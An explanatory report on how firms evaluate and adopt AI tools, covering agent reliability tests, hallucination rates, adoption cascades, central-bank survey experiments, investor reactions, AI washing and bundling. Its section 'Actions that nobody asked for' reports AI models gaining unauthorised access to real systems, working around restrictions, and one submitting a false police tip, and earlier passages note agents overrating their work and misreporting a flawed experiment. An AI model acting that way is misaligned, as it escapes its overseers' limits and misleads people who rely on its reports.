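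An early mistake can also spoil the steps that depend on it. Hong and colleagues report that during Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Each later step may have been competent, but the conclusion was wrong because the agent never checked its own set-up.

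### Do agents repeat their successes?

The best evidence on consistency comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks and compared releases over 24 months. Accuracy rose noticeably in that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from all the leading developers had similar reliability, so changing supplier would not have solved the problem.

Their tests recorded whether an agent succeeded again, whether it took similar actions in a similar order, and whether the time and money it used stayed steady. An agent that reaches the right answer in a different way each time is harder to audit and budget for, although the variation may be welcome in creative work. They calculated robustness by dividing the success rate after a change, such as a reworded request or a new data layout, by the rate before it.

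To score well on predictability, an agent should complete 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. It should also assign higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, or users can't tell which outputs to check. Rabanser and colleagues say predictability and consistency most need research. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

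The study first appeared in February 2026, so its trend is weak evidence about the models that firms can buy in December. Consistency may also lag behind accuracy partly because of how it is calculated. An agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.25 for consistency when that chance is 75%, and 0.92 when it is 98%. Consistency can therefore trail accuracy for a long time and then catch up quickly once the agent almost never fails. For tasks in the middle range, which include much of what firms are now trying to delegate, firms still have to measure consistency separately.

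### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has come closest to testing whether current models can replace an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

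Epoch AI published this round on 8 October 2026 and another on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the later round. The Claude Fable models come from Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival. The table shows the leading models' results alongside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

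| Model | Capabilities index | Average share of work requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% (October) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% (November) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% (November) |

The two November models have nearly equal benchmark scores but are 17 points apart on Epoch's work tasks, so the benchmarks would not have helped a buyer choose between them.

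Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, a lower standard than it sets for employees. Hong found that in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. In a design task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much into a graphic that it communicated little, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

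Models also rated their own output above better work by people. This undermines the error correction described above, since an agent that rates its own draft highly has no reason to repair it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether AI agents could discover a technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

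A model that scores 65% does not necessarily save 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. How much time such a draft saves depends on what is wrong with it. Someone can label an axis in a minute but may have to redo a badly designed experiment.

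Epoch's results are a limited guide for other employers. Eleven tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general, and few employees have to finish a job in one attempt without asking questions. The test also gets harder as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Leaving out tasks that models can already do makes the average result worse than it would be across all of Epoch's work.

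Tests elsewhere show the same split between routine work and judgement. Hughes and Alexander (2026) gave models 40 complete data science projects and found that most recent ones did well on structured tasks but differed considerably where the work needed judgement. They conclude that AI could approximate an entry-level data scientist on routine tasks, with someone verifying the results.

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test, with no credit for partly finished work. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, for which clients had paid $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model than those in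 Epoch's tests, succeeded on 15.8% of projects. So a model can produce a useful draft much more often than it produces work a client would accept as finished.

### Invented facts

LLMs sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports a 50% hallucination rate for Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. That is 14 points higher than the rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also led benchmarks of office work at the time, so a model can be among the most capable available and still be more inclined to guess than the version it replaces.

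The 50% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't know the right one. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20 of its 100 responses are false.

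The rate also does not carry over to professional tasks, where an employee often supplies the documents and the tool can look things up. Error rates in finished documents depend heavily on the reviewer's standard, as they did for the AI scribes. An employer that wants an error rate for its own contracts or case summaries will have to check a sample against the sources.

### Actions that nobody asked for

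Agents can also fail by doing something outside their task. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber-security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

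On 9 October Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

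In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

For an organisation thinking of adopting agents, the delay is more worrying than the tip, because Anthropic built the model and was running the evaluations, while most of its customers have less expertise and fewer records to search. The cases don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. Evaluations often put models in unusual situations on purpose, and a rate can't be calculated from a handful of incidents without a count of all the runs. But the cases do show that instructing an agent is a poor substitute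 for limiting what it can reach, and Anthropic's own remedy was to remove the access.

### How long a verdict lasts

All these results describe particular versions of the tools, which change quickly. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025, and about 16% eight months later. Mantell and Stewart report similarly fast progress in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which requires long stretches of unaided play. In six months, leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model still won only 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

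Progress also shows up when people work with the tools. In a pilot study, the independent evaluator METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. There is also little sign of a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, higher than the earlier trend predicted.

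A firm that rejected Fable 5.1 after reading Epoch's October results would have seen the model's successor score 17 points higher 40 days later. Some of that difference could reflect changes between the rounds, but a decision that a tool is not good enough can be out of date within weeks.

A good assessment of one version of a tool may also not hold for the next. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on Epoch's work in November than GPT-6 Astra had in October. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who tests new models as they come out, considers it intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering. Whether the new version is an upgrade depends on the job,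 so a firm that lets its supplier switch models automatically may get worse results on the one task it cares about.

Careful testing of a tool can easily take longer than the tested version stays in use. The audit in the earlier example needed about 210 error-free outputs to show that errors went unnoticed in less than 1.4% of the tool's outputs. A department that produces ten such documents a week would take 21 weeks to collect them, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model more than once. The department can collect outputs faster by keeping a set of past tasks and running each new version on all of them, which takes a day or so. But staff still have to grade the results. At 15 minutes per document, grading 210 documents takes more than 52 hours for every version, and a bank can spare that time far more easily than a firm of five people.

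## Do firms adopt because their competitors do?

While a firm spends five months testing an AI tool, its competitors may start using it. The firm's managers then have to decide whether to finish the tests or adopt the tool immediately. One firm's adoption can lead to another's for several reasons, and following a competitor is sensible only in some cases.

### Why a firm might follow its rivals

The most familiar reason firms follow their competitors is fear of losing business. If one accountancy firm uses an LLM to answer clients within the hour, slower firms may lose clients. They may then adopt the tool to limit their losses, even if all the firms would have been better off had nobody bought it.

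A firm may also learn from its rivals. Managers who can't tell whether a tool is worth having may assume that a similar firm had good reasons to pay for it. This doesn't require competition, since a monopolist could learn just as much from a similar firm in another country. Such learning can go wrong when it leads to what Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call an informational cascade, in which firms copy those that decided earlier and ignore their own evidence.

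Sociologists have put more weight on legitimacy, the wish to look like a properly run organisation. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike: political pressure, imitation under uncertainty, and the shared norms of professions. An organisation that doesn't know how to judge AI can copy one that it respects. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by the economists Scharfstein and Stein showing that a manager may also imitate another to gain a reputation for ability.

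The management scholar Eric Abrahamson developed a theory of management fashion in the 1990s. In this account, consultants, business schools and the business press keep supplying techniques that look new and rational, and managers adopt them to avoid seeming behind the times. Interest fades once a technique becomes ordinary.

The four accounts predict different patterns of adoption:

| Reason to follow | Whose adoption matters most | What should weaken the effect |
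|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing business | Direct competitors | Little competition in the market |
| Learning | Firms in similar circumstances, competitors or not | Good evidence on results, or experience of one's own |
| Legitimacy | Respected organisations in the same field | Results that are easy to measure |
| Fashion | Whoever gets the most publicity | The technique no longer being new |

### How a cascade starts

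In the simplest model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, firms decide one after another whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worth having as not. Suppose each firm first runs a short trial, which gives the correct result 70% of the time. Each firm sees what earlier firms decided, but not how their trials went.

The first firm to decide follows the result of its own trial. The second sees that decision and can work out what the first firm's trial showed. If its own trial disagrees, the two results cancel out and it has no reason to prefer either choice. If the first two firms have both adopted, the third should adopt even if its own trial went badly, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one bad trial. The fourth firm knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third. It therefore adopts whatever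 its own trial shows, and so does every firm after it.

If each firm's trial is 70% accurate, a cascade has a 79% chance of having begun after two firms. In a long line of firms, about one cascade in four leads to the wrong choice. A firm that relied on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others barely helps. If 11 firms pooled their trial results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 8% of the time.

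A cascade also rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse it, whereas a bandwagon that people benefit from joining gets harder to stop the longer it runs. If firms published their trial results as well as their decisions, later firms would eventually correct the error.

LLM tools fit the model in that firms can easily find out that a rival has adopted a tool, but not how often the tool gets things wrong, which the rival itself may not have measured. They fit less well because the model lets each firm decide only once, whereas an actual firm can buy a few subscriptions, see how they work out and cancel them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that learning from others can also pool scattered information efficiently.

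### Two games between two firms

In the cascade model, other firms' choices don't affect a firm's profits, but when firms compete, they do. Suppose that two competing firms must each choose between adopting a tool now and waiting, and that the numbers below are each firm's profits after all costs, including those of errors and checking.

| A firm's choice | Profit if the other waits | Profit if the other adopts |
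|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 2 |
| Adopt, when adopting alone pays well | 6 | 3 |
| Adopt, when adopting alone pays badly | 4 | 3 |

When adopting alone pays 6, each firm does better by adopting whatever the other does. It earns 6 instead of 5 if its rival waits, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival adopts. Both therefore adopt and earn 3 each, although they could have earned 5 each by waiting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the rival doesn't help, because a firm that was certain its rival would wait would still adopt. The firms avoid this outcome only if something changes the profits, such as a rule that binds them both or a more reliable tool.

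When a firm that adopts alone gets 4, there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms wait and one where both adopt. A firm that switches on its own drops from 5 to 4 in the first and from 3 to 2 in the second. If a firm thinks its rival will adopt with probability *q*, it expects 5 − 3*q* from waiting and 4 − *q* from adopting, so it does better by adopting if *q* is more than one half. Two firms that would both prefer to wait can therefore both adopt because each expects the other to. In this case, a believable promise to wait would be enough to prevent that.

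In the second game, one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to the other, which is called strategic complementarity. The gain from adopting is −1 if the rival does not adopt and +1 if it does, whereas in the first game it is 1 either way. Researchers who tell firms about their rivals and look for a reaction can therefore detect the second kind of rivalry but not the first.

Adoption is bad for the firms in both games only because of the numbers chosen. If the firms each earned 7 instead of 3 when both adopted in the second game, both waiting would still be stable, and they could be stuck waiting for each other even though both would gain from adopting together. The games also leave out customers. If the firms earn 3 instead of 5 because they passed their savings on through lower prices, customers may gain more than the firms lose, in which case adoption would not be premature.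 If the tool's errors harm customers, the outcome is worse than it looks from the firms' profits alone.

### The European Central Bank's experiment

It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether firms follow their rivals, since firms in the same industry may adopt AI at the same time just because it suits their kind of work. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, avoided this problem by randomly changing what firms believed about their rivals.

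An experiment registered as *Innovation Across Borders* was part of the European Central Bank's regular survey of firms, in the round that found that 70% of euro area firms used AI to some extent. The experiment ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025, according to its registration. Of the 5,067 firms in twelve countries that took part in the survey, 3,316 answered all the key questions, and more than half of these had fewer than 15 workers.

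Interviewers asked a senior executive at each firm what percentage of firms of similar size in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025. The executive gave one estimate for the firm's own country and one for Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the EU. The interviewers then told a random half of the firms the actual percentages from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, they asked every firm what share of similar firms would invest in AI over the next 12 months, and what share of its own investment would go to AI.

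Most firms underestimated AI investment by similar firms. Their estimates were on average 14 percentage points too low for firms in their own country and 7 points too low for those in the three large economies. Firms in every country believed that the three large economies were ahead of their own, although six of the twelve countries were above the average for those three.

The figures changed both what firms expected and what they planned:

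| Average answer for the next 12 months | Firms without the figures | Firms given the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms in own country that will invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Similar firms in Germany, France and Italy that will invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

The 1.8-point increase in planned AI investment is about a fifth of the original level and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups had been equally likely to use AI beforehand. Firms moved their estimates only partway towards the survey's figure, giving it a weight of about 0.35 and their own earlier guess the rest.

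Every firm in the informed group received both percentages, so Baumann and colleagues used the firms' different mistakes to separate the two effects. A firm that had guessed right about its own country but too low about the large economies learned mainly about foreign firms, while a firm with the opposite mistake learned mainly about domestic ones. Comparing both kinds with equally mistaken firms that received no figures, they estimate that each additional percentage point of expected domestic adoption raises a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval about 0.24 to 0.90). The estimate for foreign adoption is −0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

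These estimates roughly reproduce the simple comparison. Expected domestic adoption rose by 4.3 points, which at 0.57 per point adds 2.5 points. Expected foreign adoption rose by 3.3 points, which at −0.22 per point subtracts 0.7. The total of 1.7 or 1.8 points matches what firms said they planned. But the 0.57 applies only when a firm changes its expectations of domestic rivals alone. If a firm expected one point more adoption both at home and abroad, the same estimates would imply an increase of only about 0.35 points.

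The experiment provides stronger evidence that firms changed how much they planned to invest in AI than that they changed whether to invest at all. About three quarters of the firms that weren't given the figures already planned to invest something in AI, and the estimated effect on that share is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The question also asked about AI's share of a firm's investment, so a firm could give a higher answer without planning to spend more on AI if it cut its other investment plans.

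### Competition or learning?

Baumann and colleagues think competition helps to explain why firms responded to domestic rivals and not to foreign ones. Most firms compete mainly with others in their own country. But this pattern isn't enough to show that competition was a cause, because firms learning from one another could also produce it. A Portuguese builder may learn more about the value of AI from other Portuguese builders, who work under the same rules and in the same language, than from German ones.

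They therefore tested whether firms responded more strongly where domestic competition was likely to be fiercer. The table shows how much a firm's planned AI share increases for each additional point of expected domestic adoption.

| How they divided the firms | Probably more domestic competition | Probably less |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | 0.84 (up to €2 million) | 0.43 (above €2 million) |
| Concentration of the market | 0.80 (low) | 0.42 (high) |
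| Type of product | 0.68 (seldom traded abroad) | 0.47 (traded abroad) |
| Share of sales exported | 0.71 (low) | 0.49 (high) |

All four comparisons point towards competition, but the evidence is weak. None of the differences is larger than its standard error, so each could easily be due to chance. In every pair, the information also changed beliefs too little in at least one group to give a dependable estimate, as Baumann and colleagues warn.

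The comparison of markets has a further problem. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic rivals, the figures raised planned AI investment by almost the same amount, 0.144 points in less concentrated markets and 0.135 in more concentrated ones. The estimate in the table is higher for less concentrated markets mainly because firms there revised their beliefs less, so a similar change in plans is divided by a smaller change in beliefs. The comparison by exports has the same weakness. Learning could also explain why small firms respond more, since they are less likely to employ anyone who can assess AI.

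Evidence from Germany suggests that both competition and learning play a part. Menkhoff's registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), was to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One would receive no information, one would hear about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and one would learn how many firms in its industry used AI. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption. That looks like competition, because learning that a tool is useful would not by itself be a reason to charge less. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, which learning explains more easily than fear of losing customers does.

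The European experiment gives less support to the theories of legitimacy and fashion, although it was not designed to test them. If firms copy whoever seems most advanced, they should have responded to news about Germany, France and Italy, which they believed to be ahead, but they did not. Managers who copy a leader may have a particular company in mind, though, and they would learn nothing about it from a national average.

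### The Bank of Italy's experiment

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no clear effect on AI adoption. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) studied about 3,000 Italian firms with at least 20 employees that took part in a Bank of Italy survey between February and May 2025. The researchers asked each firm what share of similar firms used AI, robots or both, then told a randomly chosen half the figure from the previous year's survey. They then asked each firm whether it intended to use each technology by 2027.

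Italian firms also underestimated their rivals, by 24.6 points on average, and raised their expectations when they saw the figures. Their own plans changed for robots but not measurably for AI:

| Firm intends to use by 2027 | Without the figure | Effect of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points (significant) |
| AI that makes predictions | 48.1% | +2.1 points (not significant) |
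| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Firms became 0.70 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots for each additional point of adoption they expected among competitors. Among the firms that had most underestimated their rivals' adoption, learning the actual figure raised plans to use robots by 11.2 points and plans to use either kind of AI by less than 2. But the AI estimates are imprecise, and their 90% confidence intervals extend to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, which is not far from the effect on robots.

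Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, about half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Second, robots are an established technology that most owners use extensively, while most firms using AI were still experimenting with it, so a rival's robots are a stronger sign that the technology works. The study's design may also have contributed, because firms received a single figure for AI and robots combined, which a manufacturer could reasonably have taken to be mostly about robots. And a plan to "use" generative AI by 2027 can mean buying only a few subscriptions, which many firms would do without thinking about rivals.

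The two experiments conflict less than they appear to because they measured different outcomes. The Italian one measured whether a firm would use AI, and the European one measured how much of its investment would go to AI. When Baumann and colleagues converted their result to a yes-or-no measure, they found no significant effect, as in the Italian experiment. Their experiment also took place at least six months later, included many very small firms, and gave firms a figure for AI alone. Competitors may therefore influence how much a firm invests in AI even if they have little effect on whether it starts using it.

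The Italian result also doesn't rule out competition as a cause of AI adoption. In the first of the two games, each firm adopts regardless of what it believes about the other, so information about rivals wouldn't change its decision, even though rivalry traps both firms. About half of the Italian firms planned to adopt AI without having seen any figures, and the experiment can't show whether fear of competitors was one of their reasons.

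In the Italian experiment, the response was somewhat stronger in more concentrated markets and among firms with higher profit margins, where competition should matter less, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues infer that learning must play some role. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* concludes more firmly than the study does that fear of falling behind was a strong motive for buying robots.

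About 95% of the firms also filled in the questionnaire in a way that let them change their first guess after seeing the right answer, and some apparently did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced the guesses with predictions based on each firm's characteristics. The estimate of 0.70 depends on these predictions, but the 6.7-point effect on robots does not, because it compares only the two groups' plans.

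### From plans to spending

Both central-bank experiments measured what executives said they would do, minutes after reading about their competitors. Some executives may have given the answer they thought was expected. Others may have meant what they said but later run out of money, found the tool disappointing or forgotten. Cullen and colleagues hope to compare the Italian firms' plans with later surveys and with tax and customs records.

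Menkhoff did follow firms over time and found that the change in beliefs led some to adopt AI. Firms in the informed groups were more likely to have adopted it a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This makes it less likely that such experiments capture only changes in what people say. But the information covered productivity as well as competitors, so the result does not show that information about competitors alone would have had this effect.

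None of the experiments measured whether the additional investment paid off, so none can show that it was premature. A firm that raises its planned AI share from 8% to 10% might spend the extra money on an untested tool or on testing, and it might have been investing too little before. Both central-bank studies lean towards underinvestment as the explanation and suggest that governments publicise how many firms are adopting AI, as a cheap supplement to subsidies. They base this on evidence that firms are misinformed about each other, not on evidence that more AI investment would be profitable. The cascade model gives a reason for caution, since knowing that others have adopted AI, but not with what results, leads firms to ignore their own trials. A campaign that published measured gains and error rates would avoid that problem.

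### Do firms exaggerate what their rivals are doing?

Surveys suggest that firms tend to underestimate their competitors' use of AI, which contradicts the common explanation that managers adopt hastily because they imagine everyone else is far ahead. European firms that did not have the actual figures expected 24% of similar domestic firms to invest in AI over the following year, but about 28% had already done so by June 2025. In Italy, 93% of firms underestimated their rivals' use of AI and robots by at least 2.5 points, and only 5% overestimated it by that much. If beliefs about rivals affect investment as Baumann and colleagues estimate, the typical firm's underestimate reduced its AI investment.

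Part of the gap may come from the questions. The European figure counted any firm that had ever invested in AI, however little. An executive who guessed 15% may have been thinking of serious investment and been nearly right, since few euro area firms call their own use of AI significant. Some of the "true" figures were also rough, because Baumann and colleagues calculated them separately for 96 groups of firms, the smallest with three respondents. But such errors should go in both directions, and the firms mostly guessed too low.

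The surveys also asked only how many rivals had invested, and none of the experiments asked executives how much they thought their rivals gained from the investment. Managers may overestimate those gains, or worry about one prominent competitor regardless of what the rest of the industry does. Investors and vendors can add to the pressure with claims about what AI achieves.

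## What do investors, vendors and publicity add to the pressure?

Managers also hear about AI from people who don't compete with them. Investors may sell the shares of a firm that seems to be falling behind, vendors add AI to software the firm already uses, and AI developers, consultancies and journalists publish forecasts that make waiting look risky. There is good causal evidence that AI news moves share prices, but the evidence that this changes what managers do comes mostly from their own accounts. Vendors' prices and default settings are documented, but their effect on use isn't. The best evidence on publicity is a German experiment.

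### Do investors reward adoption?

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the days around an announcement and average the totals across many firms, which removes much of the effect of unrelated news.

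Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) applied this method to the release of ChatGPT. They estimated how much of each firm's work generative AI could affect, and found that over the next two weeks the most exposed firms earned abnormal returns 5% higher than the rest. The gain came mainly from firms where AI could take over workers' core tasks. Few firms could have put ChatGPT to serious use within two weeks, so investors were betting on future savings rather than rewarding adoption.

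Investors react less favourably when firms announce their own AI plans. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, examined 526 announcements by large European firms between 2015 and 2024. Shares fell by an average of 0.176% over three days, or €17.6 million for a company worth €10 billion. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, and firms choose when to announce, perhaps to offset bad news. Still, the result does not support the idea that announcing an AI project lifts the share price.

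*How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation* (Kanzian and Klotzke, 2026), a student project on large US companies, found higher long-term valuations among firms that devoted more of their annual reports to AI, but no short-term gain from writing about it more positively. The link with long-term valuations may exist because highly valued technology companies have more AI to write about. A study covered in Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* found that no public sign of AI adoption predicted share returns over the following four months, after adjusting for risk.

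Managers may have more reason to fear a fall in the share price than to hope for a rise. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at share prices around AI news in early 2026 and found that they fell most at firms whose revenue AI most directly threatened. The study is exploratory. Trading in service vendors' shares roughly doubled around the main event it studied, on 24 February, but so did trading in the comparison companies.

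The results do not show whether adopting AI would have protected the threatened firms. If investors think AI will make a firm's service unnecessary, buying AI licences for its staff may not change their minds. None of these studies followed the firms to see whether a fall in share price led them to spend more on AI, so they do not establish that investors cause adoption.

### What boards and executives report

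The evidence here comes only from surveys. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns* that executives fear for their jobs as companies begin to judge them on how widely they have rolled out AI. An executive judged this way has a reason to expand a tool's use before anyone has measured its errors. At the end of 2025, the advisory firm Teneo found that chief executives would keep spending heavily on AI despite patchy returns (Mousicos, 2025, *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns*). They may be giving in to pressure, but they may also expect the returns to come later.

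Boards often lack the knowledge to judge what they are asking for. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, found that directors see AI as the area where boards most need to build their abilities. Among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Yet only 27% of directors rated specialised expertise as very important in choosing the next board member, while 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important.

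The managers who know the tools best may not control the money. Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI and found that few controlled the investment decisions that determine where AI systems go (EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026)). But 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, so there is also pressure to slow down. Some of those delays were presumably for the testing that careful adoption requires.

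Most of these surveys come from companies that sell advice or technology to the executives they question. Respondents are also explaining their own motives, and an executive whose AI project disappoints may prefer to say the board insisted on it.

### AI washing

If investors want to hear about AI, a firm can supply the talk without the technology. Overstating the use or abilities of AI in this way is called AI washing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, has brought several cases:

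| Company and date of case | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (March 2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not built that capability |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (January 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders |
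| Nate, a shopping app (April 2025) | Its AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors completed them by hand |

Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty. Both Delphia and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, while the entry for Nate is an allegation against its founder. All three companies were selling a product that supposedly ran on AI, so the cases provide little evidence of how often ordinary adopters, such as banks or retailers, exaggerate their use of it.

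*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tries to separate use from hype by relying on the annual reports that large US companies file with the SEC, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. By this measure, 11% of the companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services. Together they made up 21% of the companies, up from 5% in 2022. Two thirds of the companies with deep integration were technology companies, and only about 18 of the 500 were from other sectors. A manager who judges other industries by what technology companies report will therefore overestimate how far those industries have adopted AI.

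AI washing could lead other firms to adopt too early by exaggerating the benefits. But the firm that does it could have less need to rush an untested tool into use, if a press release is enough to satisfy its investors.

Companies may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, because automation sounds better to investors than falling sales. In a survey by the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, 53% of chief executives planned reductions in some areas and 86% were redesigning roles, career paths and teams (Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*). Those answers don't establish that AI was the reason for the reductions. When the Census Bureau asked US firms directly in the winter of 2025–26, 2% said they employed fewer people because of AI. Both figures can be right, because the Census Bureau's survey took place months earlier and includes many small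 firms. To test whether AI explains the cuts, researchers would need to know how much of the work in those jobs AI was already doing before they were cut.

### Adoption without a decision to buy

A vendor can spread an AI tool without persuading anyone to buy it, by adding it to software that customers already depend on and raising the price. Suppose an office suite is worth 100 to a firm and costs 80. An AI assistant is worth only 5 to the firm and costs 20 on its own, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the vendor then sells the two only as a bundle for 95, the firm still gains 10 by buying it, because the bundle is worth 105 to the firm. So it pays 15 more for an assistant it values at 5 rather than lose the suite.

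The bundle can also leave the firm with a worse tool. Without the bundle, the firm would buy a rival's assistant that is worth 12 to it and costs 10. Once it has the bundled assistant, worth 5, switching adds only 7 in value for a price of 10. The work of moving to another suite, which neither calculation includes, makes customers even less likely to leave.

These are actual price changes after vendors added AI:

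| Plan | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal, Australia, per year | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Microsoft 365 Family, Australia, per year | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, United Kingdom, per year | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |
| Google Workspace Business Standard, United States, per user per month | $12 | $14 | 17% |

Google's is the only business plan in the table. Google used to charge $20 per user per month to add its Gemini assistant to Workspace, its office software. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the standard plans and raised their price by $2 per user, which every customer pays. Leaving aside running costs and lost customers, Google earns more from the bundle if fewer than one user in ten would have had the separate add-on.

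Vendors may be able to charge such low prices without selling below cost, because models have become cheaper to run. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. A tool that pays for itself at a subsidised price may no longer do so when the subsidy ends, and by then the firm may have reorganised its work around the tool.

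Bundling an AI assistant with existing software mainly spreads access, and many employees may never open it. But bundling also removes an occasion for testing, because a new purchase usually needs someone's approval, while a feature added in an update may reach staff before anyone has checked it for errors.

### The cases against Microsoft

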